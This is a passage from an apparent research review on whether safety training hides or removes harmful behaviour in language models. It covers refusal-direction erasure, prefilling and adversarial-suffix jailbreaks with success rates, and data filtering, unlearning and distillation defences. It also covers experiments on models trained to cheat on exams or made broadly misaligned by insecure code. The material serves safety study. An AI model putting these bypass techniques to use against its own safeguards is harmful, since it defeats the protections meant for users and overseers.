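*Mission Impossible* puts the suppression view into statistical terms. It splits a prompt into a concept, such as how to bake a cake, and a query, the wording around it. It assumes that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, while the query changes their probabilities. Its first theorem limits how much a model that fits its training text can differ from the distribution that text came from. The paper concludes that if harmful concepts make up a fair share of the text, a model that fits the text well will also reproduce the harmful answers.

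The second step concerns the model after safety training, where a prompt counts as a jailbreak if it gives harmful answers a combined probability of at least some small threshold p. An adversary who can sample repeatedly then needs about 1/p attempts. However, the paper assumes that harmful answers survive training. It supports this assumption by citing the KL penalty and experiments in which others extracted harmful answers by changing how they sampled, but it concedes in a footnote that training can push the probability close to zero. So the theorem shows what follows if training suppresses harmful answers without removing them, but it can't be evidence that training does so.

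The accompanying experiment is more informative. If the penalty ties the trained model to a starting model that answers harmful requests, then using a better-behaved reference model should reduce harmful answers. The paper compares ordinary DPO with a version that calculates the reference model's probabilities as if each harmful prompt included a reminder about ethical standards. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that got a harmful answer, as scored by a judge.

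| Model | Asked directly | Average over ten attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6% | 43.5% |
| After ordinary DPO | 0% | 31.2% |
| After DPO with the safer reference | 0% | 23.0% |

After ordinary DPO, direct requests never worked, but attacks still worked nearly a third of the time, as the relative claim predicts. The attacks were also less successful than before, which is the opposite of what the absolute claim predicts. The starting model had already learned to follow instructions, so this is not a comparison with a base model. The safer reference reduced the attacks' success further, with a small drop in a general helpfulness score, from 6.8 to 6.6. The penalty's anchor therefore seems to be part of the reason that harmful answers survive, but it can hardly be the whole reason, given how many attacks still worked.

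Dutt and colleagues try to measure how much harm remains when developers add filters to trained models. Their filters sample up to 64 answers to a prompt and pick one that looks safe. For the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Super, their simplest filter cut the rate of harmful answers from 24% with a single answer to 12% with 16 and 9% with 64. For a small Llama 3.2 model, the rate fell from 42% to 28% and then 26%. They call the remaining harm a "harm floor", which ranged from 9% to 29% across the models and filters in their main results.

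The survival of some harmful answers can't by itself explain a floor this high. If every answer independently had a 24% chance of being harmful, and the filter could recognise a safe one, then choosing from 16 answers would leave a harmful one about once in eight billion prompts. The remaining 12% must come from prompts on which nearly every answer counted as harmful, or from mistakes by the filter or the judge. The judge checked for signs of refusal and for features such as step-by-step instructions and hacking terms, which a harmless explanation for defenders can easily contain. Dutt and colleagues warn that their labels come from heuristics rather than people, and that the floors are not definitive lower bounds. They also didn't compare models before and after safety training, so their result concerns the difficulty of filtering and adds little to the case that training only suppresses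 a behaviour.

### Inside the trained models

A more direct approach is to look inside the model for the parts that produce a suppressed behaviour. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer reads a list of numbers, called the activations, and adds to those numbers. Units called neurons do much of this. The more closely the activations match a neuron's trigger pattern, the more of its output pattern the neuron adds. Some output patterns make particular words more likely. Researchers can record the activations and neurons, change them, and see how this affects the text.

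Early work used models small enough to understand completely. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) took models that could count how often a given symbol appeared in a string and fine-tuned them to count a different symbol. In some of the training data, the second count always exceeded the first by a fixed number, so a model could get the right answer by keeping its old counter and adding a constant. Fine-tuning mostly produced changes of this kind, which Jain and colleagues call a "wrapper" around an intact ability. Deleting a few weights or neurons, or retraining briefly, often brought back the old behaviour. The researchers found similar effects in models trained on simple children's stories. The new tasks were small changes to old ones, which makes a wrapper easy to learn, but refusing is arguably a small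 change too, since the model only has to learn when not to use what it knows.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied preference training on ordinary language in GPT-2 medium, an older base model. They trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's activations and used it to find neurons whose outputs promote insults and obscenities. They then trained the model with DPO to prefer inoffensive text, which lowered its average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208.

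The toxic neurons were still there after DPO, with practically the same triggers and outputs, but their input had changed. Tiny adjustments in earlier layers added up to a shift in the activations, so they matched the toxic triggers less closely. When Lee and colleagues strengthened the triggers of a handful of these neurons, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, and the model's fluency didn't suffer. They suggest, but did not test, that the KL penalty explains why DPO spread its changes so thinly, since Jain and colleagues' fine-tuning had no such penalty and produced changes concentrated in a few places.

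*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) overturned part of this explanation by showing that DPO works mostly through small shifts across all the neurons, rather than by avoiding a few toxic ones. The researchers repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three newer models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. They took each model before DPO and set only the toxic neurons to their average activity after DPO. This produced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, and only about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B. The rest came from changes across all the neurons. After DPO, a little over half of them pushed less towards toxicity and the others pushed more, for a net reduction.

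Both teams found that the weights hardly changed. On a scale where 1 means two patterns point in exactly the same direction, the neurons' output patterns before and after DPO scored about 0.99. This is weak evidence that nothing was lost. Small changes to many weights can teach a model something new, so they could presumably also damage what it had already learned. Lee and colleagues brought toxicity back by strengthening a few triggers, which is much better evidence that the means to produce it had survived, though only in GPT-2.

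### Refusal as a separate part

For dangerous requests, refusal matters more than toxic language. The best-known result on refusal comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each one they found a single direction, a pattern in the activations, that separated harmful requests from harmless ones and controlled refusal. When they erased that direction, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests and kept nearly all their other abilities. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests; one declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

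This is strong evidence for suppression because Arditi and colleagues calculated the direction from requests alone, without any examples of harmful answers. Such a direction can't contain the chemistry or computer code that a harmful answer needs, so any such knowledge in the altered models must have been there already. However, automated judges scored the answers for harmfulness, and an answer can be harmful in tone but useless in practice. The erasure also didn't always defeat other safeguards. When the Llama 2 models ran with their standard safety instructions, 4% to 23% of harmful requests succeeded after the erasure, compared with 61% to 80% without those instructions.

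Recent studies have qualified the idea that refusal depends on one direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages that reviews this research, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found in the same year that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. An attack that stops a model from refusing may therefore leave its representation of the request as harmful in place. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for lack of ability or information, and finds a different direction for each. Erasing these directions left other components of refusal in place, although the kinds of refusal also shared a common core.

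These findings suggest that refusal is harder to disable than a single switch would be, but not that safety training erased the behaviour that refusal blocks. Training seems to build refusal from parts that were already present. In *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) found that refusal in seven models could depend on very few units, and that those units already responded to harmful requests in the base models they checked.

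### Readable traces and usable abilities

A model that refuses a dangerous request may still contain the dangerous concept. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks. A classifier trained on activations may pick up something the model never uses. Jain and colleagues count a model as having an ability if a simple readout from some layer gives the right answer, whether or not the model would ever output that answer. This definition suits their counting tasks, where they knew exactly what each model had learned. It is too broad for judging safety, because even a perfectly trained model has to recognise a request about explosives to refuse it.

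Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, address this problem by comparing models that refuse equally well but were trained differently. They gave safety training to one copy of each of several small Qwen1.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters), and trained another copy on 1,000 harmful answers before giving it the same safety training. Both copies then gave almost no harmful answers on a standard test. Yang and colleagues translated the activations at intermediate layers into the 20 words they most favoured, and had a language model count how many of these named a harmful goal or a means to it. The language model put words about recognising danger or responding safely into other categories, so that signs of caution were not counted as harmful.

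The copies with a harmful past generally showed more dangerous words and returned to harmful answers sooner when harmful training resumed. So two models can refuse equally often and still differ internally. But the largest average gap in dangerous words, in the 4-billion-parameter model, was only about 0.1 of a word out of 20. With a simpler method of translation, the gap shrank by more than half in two of the models and vanished in the third. The experiment also compares two routes to a safe model, rather than one model before and after safety training. It shows that safety training can leave traces of earlier harmful training, but not how much of the original ability remains in them.

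A model can also keep the internal traces of safety training after losing the behaviour. In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Messenger (2026) measured how clearly 14 open models separated harmful from harmless requests internally, and how often they complied with 20 harmful requests. Some were chat models that other people had modified to stop them refusing. Models with clearer separation tended to comply less, but the relationship was loose. The correlation was −0.55, and the rank correlation was weaker and compatible with chance. One of the modified models complied 97% of the time but kept the internal separation almost perfectly, so anyone inspecting only its activations would have concluded that its safety training was intact.

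Changing a model's activations and seeing the behaviour return is better evidence that training hid it than reading the activations is. The return of toxicity is weaker evidence than the return of detailed, correct instructions, because rudeness is easy to create from scratch. The most convincing demonstration would restore answers that experts had checked for accuracy.

Such interventions also require access to the model's weights. A researcher might set an activation pattern by hand that no prompt produces, and a chat user couldn't exploit that pattern. There is some evidence that text can have a similar effect. Arditi and colleagues found that adding certain adversarial strings to a harmful request weakened the same refusal signal they had erased by hand.

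## The view that training can remove a behaviour or make it costly to reach

The argument that training suppresses behaviours rather than removing them rests on the KL penalty, the fading training signal and the small changes to the weights, all of which depend on how developers usually train models. Developers could instead leave the dangerous text out of pretraining, or confine what the model learns from it to parts of the network that they later remove. They could also train a new network to copy the model's good behaviour, or train the model to recover once it has started to misbehave. If any of these methods removes a behaviour, suppression without removal is a defect of the other methods and not a general feature of training.

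### Never teaching the knowledge

A model trained on perfectly filtered data would never have the removed knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) came close to this for biology that might help someone make a weapon. They flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords, 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Their stronger filter dropped every flagged document. In their weaker filter, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored those it judged harmless. The classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters.

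The study tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on harmless biology that is close to the dangerous kind. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, compared with 25% for random guessing. The study therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss of general knowledge.

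O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text from the missing field, over about 10,000 steps. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps, and the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best of them. In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned models on encyclopedia text unrelated to the missing biology. Models protected by circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its activations on dangerous subjects, quickly recovered their knowledge of biology, so they must have had it all along. The filtered models' scores didn't change after the same fine-tuning.

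However, the attack used only 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the amount used to pretrain these models, and took 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this isn't much, and that someone who can run 100 training steps can run thousands. They expect the text to be harder to get than the computing power, since the makers of their benchmark and its document collection reported spending over $200,000.

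Dropping whole documents is also imprecise. GPT-2's developers removed French pages from its training data, but it still picked up basic French from phrases quoted in English ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they could train would be too weak to show real dangerous abilities. With token filtering, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models, which is encouraging because the worry is about models far larger than these.

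Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, asked whether a developer can go further and make a subject harder to learn than if the model had merely never met it. They also used medicine and filtered out the most medical documents. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in reverse on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them. Afterwards they counted how much medical text each model needed before it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. These are the results for their largest model, which had about a billion parameters:

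| Treatment | Fine-tuning needed (millions of tokens) |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 |
| Filtering documents, then standard unlearning | 0.15 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, with reverse steps during pretraining | 2.09 |

Unlearning is training intended to delete particular knowledge from a finished model. After the reverse steps, relearning took about 20 times as much training as it did after filtering alone, up from three times in the smallest model. By this measure, training can make knowledge harder to recover than filtering does.

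But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of that model's pretraining text, and filtering alone lasted just 100,000 tokens. Filtering looks much weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance* because the two studies use different tests of whether an attack has succeeded. Here, the attacked model has to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model trained on educational web pages. That unfiltered model isn't especially good at predicting them, so an attacker may catch up partly by teaching the style of the papers. Answering questions about particular facts, as in *Deep Ignorance*, takes more. On medical questions, the largest model with reverse steps still did worse than the one with filtering alone after an attack about eight times as long, though by then it was level with the token-filtered one. The amount of training needed for relearning can therefore be compared only within a study.

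O'Brien and colleagues also tried supplementing filtering with documents containing false biology. This didn't convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous material. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

### Putting the knowledge where it can be cut out

Filters miss some unwanted documents, and the whole network learns from those. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, train the model on the unwanted text but control which parts of the network learn from it. They reserve some neurons and attention heads (the units that carry information between tokens) for the unwanted subject, and text labelled as unwanted changes only these. The reserved parts are off when the model trains on text labelled as safe, so the rest of the network learns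 to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Text with no clear label can change any part of the network. But in experiments with a small bilingual model, unlabelled text in the unwanted language mostly changed the reserved parts, presumably because they already handled that language. This gives the method some protection against labelling errors, whereas filtering has no such protection.

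In a larger test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia, then removed biology by cutting out the parts of the model reserved for it. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of fine-tuning to bring the model's biology back to the level of an ordinary model. This took 85 million tokens when a narrow filter had been applied to the training data, 92 million when a broad filter had also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science, and 13 million after standard unlearning. Cutting out the reserved parts therefore worked about as well as filtering, although the method made training on general knowledge 6% less efficient.

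Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, build removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language into one model. A developer could then switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it out for everyone else, without training a separate model for each kind of user. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, removing a module protected against an attack meant to recover its knowledge about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data did. However, the attack used only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with more data to recover some of the knowledge, as would also happen with a filtered model.

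All of this has to happen during pretraining, so it can't be applied to models that already exist. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to relocate hazardous knowledge within a model that has already been trained. They work with mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. They find the experts that hazardous text uses more than general text does, and add copies of them as new experts. In further training, hazardous text changes only the new experts and general text changes only the old ones, while extra penalties train the router to keep the two kinds of text apart. They then remove the new experts. A good deal of the hazardous knowledge remains in the rest of the model, so they finish with a light round of standard unlearning.

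The next table gives scores on a test of hazardous biology, where guessing would get 25%. The last two columns give the scores after 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning on text from which Jin and colleagues had removed the life-science material.

| Model | Original | Experts cut out | Plus light unlearning | Cut model, then fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with the experts in, then cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
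| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 62.9% | 32.4% | 63.0% | 42.8% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% | 64.6% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% | 55.7% | 41.3% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the last column, where Qwen3.5's 42.8% compares well with 78.3% for the best of the rival unlearning methods after the same fine-tuning. But that figure applies to a developer who does all the fine-tuning before cutting the experts out. For someone who downloads the finished model and fine-tunes it, the relevant column is the one before, where Qwen3.5 went from 32.4% back to 63.0%. The fine-tuning text contained no life sciences, so that knowledge must have remained in the weights.

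In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, the score after fine-tuning is almost exactly what it was after the experts were cut out and before the light unlearning. Fine-tuning seems to have undone the unlearning and left the effect of the cut intact. Gemma 4 kept some of the effect of both. Two treatments of the same model did not last equally well, which supports the idea that the method matters. The result also means that cutting out the experts removed only part of the knowledge. An attacker would also use biology text rather than avoid it.

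### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ran an experiment close to the decisive one proposed in the opening section. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and a control of the same design on English alone. Then they fine-tuned the bilingual model to give the same probabilities as the control on text in both languages, until the KL divergence between them was close to zero. The bilingual model's outputs now showed no more knowledge of Korean than the control's. Yet when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

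So a model can match a never-taught model almost perfectly in its outputs and still keep much of what it learned. This is probably the clearest evidence for the suppression view. But the researchers also trained a third network from random weights to match the control in the same way, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the control. The two networks trained to match the control had the same target behaviour but different starting weights.

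Training one network to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation. Normally there is no control model that was never taught the unwanted skill, so Lee and colleagues next used the bilingual model itself, after ordinary unlearning, as the teacher. The fresh network still took far longer to relearn Korean than its teacher did, and in some cases nearly as long as a model trained on filtered data. The same held for a model that had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. The student mostly doesn't pick up knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights but doesn't show in its outputs. For this to work, the teacher's outputs have to show the wanted skills and not the unwanted ones. One teacher got only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems right and still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems. Its student was less resistant to relearning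 than the student of a teacher that scored 80% and 1.3%.

The drawback is the expense of training a new network. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. If θ stands for the weights after unlearning and N for random noise, the damaged weights are

(1 − α)·θ + α·β·N,

where α sets how much of the old network to destroy and β sets the strength of the noise. With α at zero nothing changes, and with both at one the network starts afresh. The developer then distils the unlearned model into its own damaged copy until the useful abilities return. More damage gave more resistance and took longer to repair. At the strong end, the method matched retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing power and with labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining text.

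A mild version of this made hazardous biology and cybersecurity harder for a real model, Gemma-2-2B, to relearn, but its score on a general-knowledge test fell by 4.88%. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, since they used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data. A large developer could afford far more. Many developers already distil their models to make them cheaper to run, and unlearning first would add little to the cost.

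### Practising recovery from misbehaviour

The tests of filtering, removable parts and distillation above all dealt with knowledge or skills. A method called PEARL deals with dispositions, and it keeps the old network. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first trained two kinds of model to misbehave, so they would know exactly what they were trying to suppress.

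One kind of model learned to cheat on exams from fine-tuning on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 80% of which came with a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as a claim that a senior researcher had given that answer. The measure of cheating is how often a hint makes the model switch to the wrong option on questions it answers correctly without one. The other kind, which has no such trigger, was fine-tuned only on computer code with security flaws. Such training is known to cause bad behaviour well outside programming, and this model gave harmful answers to everyday remarks. A developer can counter the cheating with correct answers to questions that contain hints, but has only general examples of safe behaviour to use on the second model.

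PEARL addresses the fading signal by putting the model in the middle of bad answers that it would now rarely begin. He and colleagues store cheating answers from the misbehaving model, cut them off at random points, and force the model being trained to continue from the cut. They also include ordinary starts. From each starting point the model writes several continuations, and the software scores them, with +1 for the right answer and −1 for the planted one. Each continuation then gets an advantage,

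A = (r − μ)/σ,

where r is its score and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores from the same starting point. Training makes continuations with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It doesn't reinforce the forced opening itself.

Suppose the model writes four continuations from an ordinary start and all four are right. Their scores are identical, so the model learns nothing from them. If it is forced to start halfway into a cheating answer, perhaps only one of the four recovers. With a score of 1 for the recovery and −1 for each failure, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. The recovery then gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so the model can learn from the scores again.

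GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, followed the hints 26.1% of the time before it was trained to cheat and 70.3% of the time afterwards. Starting from the trained model, He and colleagues applied each method, then retrained the resulting models in two ways, on the cheating data and on unrelated reasoning problems.

| Method | Cheating at once | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated examples |
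|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Reinforcement learning without forced openings | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

PEARL performed best throughout, and it kept the model's accuracy on questions without hints at 58.7%, close to its original level. Fine-tuning on recovery examples, a method adapted from earlier work by Qi and colleagues, left the cheating rate at 8.4%, so the forced openings helped more when the model had to work out its own recovery than when it was given examples to learn from.

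It is unclear whether PEARL removed the cheating. Training on 2,000 examples first raised the original model's cheating rate from 26.1% to 70.3%, while training the PEARL model on the same number raised its rate only from 2.0% to 21.8%. On this rough comparison, the cheating was harder to bring back than to teach. However, the two training runs may have differed in other ways, and the model treated with ordinary fine-tuning instead of PEARL also reached only 35.5%. A more careful comparison would start an untreated model and a treated one at the same level of cheating.

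On Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, PEARL again led to less cheating at first, with a rate of 1.6% against 3.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. Both rates were about 7.5% after 500 cheating examples, and after 2,000 the rate was clearly lower with ordinary fine-tuning. He and colleagues attribute this reversal to the hint, which gives ordinary fine-tuning a precise target.

PEARL's advantage was greatest on the model with no trigger. It cut harmful answers from 29.5% to about 1%, while ordinary fine-tuning cut them to 3.8%. After training on 18,000 further examples of insecure code, the rate rose to 14.8% in the ordinarily fine-tuned model but stayed below 2% in the PEARL model. The model that supplied the reward had also judged the answers, so He and colleagues repeated the scoring with other judges. One of these judges rated 0.5% of the PEARL model's answers harmful after the 18,000 examples, compared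 with about 30% for a model that seems to be the original, with no earlier training on insecure code. If it is the original, PEARL left the model much harder to corrupt in this way than it was at the start.

That is the best result for this view on a disposition, but the attack was indirect. Training on insecure code corrupts a model because the model generalises from programming to everything else, and PEARL may have blocked that generalisation without making hostility itself hard to teach. Someone who wanted a hostile model would fine-tune it on hostile answers. The forced openings for each task also came from a single misbehaving model, so they cover only the ways that model goes wrong. Finally, resistance to retraining is weak evidence of resistance to a cleverly chosen prompt.

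### Supplied facts, dispositions and lost knowledge

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, and the filtered models did well on them when given a passage containing each answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two defences complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can look the passage up can also read it without the model's help. This is fair for a single fact, but less so for a task that requires combining many facts, where a capable model would be most useful. Filtering therefore protects best when the missing knowledge is hard to find.

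Filtering training data may also do little about dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, in which models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than models trained on data that included it. O'Brien and colleagues also tested some of Maini and colleagues' filtered models and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. They suggest that precise facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a willingness to insult people or comply with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge. If so, filtering out toxic text mainly removes examples that could have helped the model learn to recognise toxicity.

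The problem with toxicity doesn't seem to carry over to knowledge, at least in small models, where lacking dangerous knowledge doesn't appear to make a model worse at refusing dangerous requests. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, and the token-filtered ones learned this better than the unfiltered one.

The remaining objection is that these methods also remove useful knowledge. According to Shilov and colleagues, when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. The rest would be harmless text, much of it probably biology. Rathi and Radford found that removing individual tokens lost less biology knowledge than removing whole documents, for the same loss of medical knowledge. In Glarou and Jaggi's models, reverse steps hurt performance on biology questions more than filtering alone did,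 although the extra damage was smaller in the two largest models than in the smallest.

Cutting the knowledge out later also damages neighbouring knowledge. After Jin and colleagues removed the models' biology experts, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of the fall in general-knowledge test scores, though they made up only 15% of the test. Intern-S2 scored 68% on those subjects after the treatment, compared with 86% for a copy given only the light unlearning. That copy kept its neighbouring knowledge, but ordinary fine-tuning also restored almost all of its hazardous biology knowledge, raising its score in that area from 33% to 81%.

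## Does suppression reach past the first words? Evidence from prefilling, decoding and repeated sampling

If safety training only hides a harmful answer, the answer should come back once someone gets the model past the point where it normally refuses. The most direct way to test this is prefilling, in which the user writes the first words of the answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that the harmful answer often did come back. The paper calls the underlying problem shallow safety alignment, meaning that safety training changes the base model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of an answer.

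Qi and colleagues tested models on 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock refusals 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT opened with a single stock phrase 96.7% of the time. The researchers then made the base models, which had no safety training, begin their answers with a refusal. Llama's base model normally gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. With a refusal opening, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording, and Gemma's fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The base models had learned from ordinary writing that text that begins with a refusal seldom goes on to comply. Safety training could therefore make a model look almost perfectly safe by changing only how its answers begin.

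To test whether training had taken this shortcut, they collected another model's harmful answers to the same requests. At each position in these answers, they calculated the KL divergence between the trained and base models' next-token predictions. It was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. So once a harmful answer is under way, the trained model predicts the next token much as the base model would.

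Prefilling the first five tokens of a harmful answer made Llama-2-7B-Chat give harmful answers 42.1% of the time, up from almost never. Prefilling ten tokens raised the rate to 51.5%, and forty raised it to 57.0%. Most of the protection was therefore gone after five tokens. The rate levelled off well below 100%, partly because the base model didn't answer every request harmfully either.

### Why training leaves the later words alone

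The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Training can make this product arbitrarily small by lowering only the first factor. Qi and colleagues point out that the usual methods don't require lowering the second. People who write example answers don't naturally write ones that begin to help with a bomb and then refuse. Reinforcement learning rarely supplies such cases either, because a model that reliably refuses hardly ever reaches the middle of a harmful answer.

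*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* proves that training changes mostly the early tokens of an answer when those tokens make the later ones nearly certain, even if the later tokens are in the training data. When a model trains on an example answer, the push on the score of the correct next token is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01 and the tenth a probability of 0.99, because the first nine make it obvious, the push is 0.99 on the first word and 0.01 on the tenth.

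Real text isn't that predictable. In the two Llama base models the paper examined, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5, where the push is still half its maximum. Predictability is therefore only part of the explanation. It may matter more that the later words of a refusal always follow its earlier words, so learning them, however strongly, doesn't teach a model what to do after a harmful opening.

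### Teaching the model to turn back

The obvious remedy is to supply the missing examples, so Qi and colleagues wrote 256 of them, each with a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples, together with ordinary requests to keep it useful. In half of the training draws from the 256 examples, they left out the harmful beginning, and in the rest it was up to 100 tokens long. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of requests for which the attack got a harmful answer.

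| Attack | Before | After recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| Forced opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forced opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Text added to the request, found by automated search | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changed sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The third row matters for people who can only type requests. That kind of search usually looks for text that makes an agreeable opening likely, so it exploits the same weakness through the request itself. Recovery examples halved its success, but they reduced the success of forced openings much more. The model became only slightly less useful, with judges preferring its answers to a standard competitor's 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

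So suppression can reach further into an answer if the training includes the right examples, but how much further is less clear. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* repeated the exercise with harmful beginnings of 50 tokens and then tested other lengths. It also showed that inserting harmful text after a model has begun to refuse can make the rest of the answer harmful. As a defence, it trained a third copy of the model to recover from such insertions, placing each one where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text.

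| Further training of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Forced opening, 25 tokens | Forced opening, 100 tokens | Later insertion, 25 tokens | Later insertion, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from openings | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from insertions | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Protection fades as the forced text grows beyond what the model trained on, and training on openings carries over only partly to other positions. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found the same with longer forced text. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, a version of Gemma 2 trained on recovery examples refused between 47% and 61% of the time on four sets of requests, while the ordinary version almost never refused. Claude Sonnet 4, which Zhang and colleagues describe as strongly trained in this respect, refused less than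 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

These long openings are a severe test, but they take effort to produce. Zhang and colleagues got theirs from a model that they had fine-tuned to be harmful. Someone who already has such a model and 500 tokens of a harmful answer has little need for a second model to continue it. They also counted refusals by looking for stock phrases in the next 50 tokens, which doesn't measure how useful the continuation was.

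They also found that refusal came back when they inserted, partway through the answer, the special marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Claude Sonnet 4 then refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. In open models, a simple classifier reading the activations at that marker could tell harmful answers from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy. The trained models evidently still encoded whether an answer was harmful, but had learned to act on that information almost only at the start of a turn.

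Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) found similar evidence in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*. They added examples to the prompt in which an answer began by agreeing and then switched to a refusal with "however". For Vicuna-7B, a small open model, this cut the success rate of forced openings from 92.5% to 15.0% without changing the weights, while examples of plain refusals made no difference. The models also began to refuse harmless requests.

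### Fifty open models in 2026

Most of this evidence comes from small models, several of them old. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) is the largest study so far. It tested 50 open-weight models from six developers on 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The study made 115 attempts per request, using prepared openings of 23 kinds with five versions of each.

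This study has an unusually good control. Struppek and colleagues also put each request to the models 115 times with no forced opening, so extra attempts alone couldn't explain the difference. Two other models graded the answers without being shown the forced words, and an attack counted as successful only if both rated the answer substantially helpful for causing harm.

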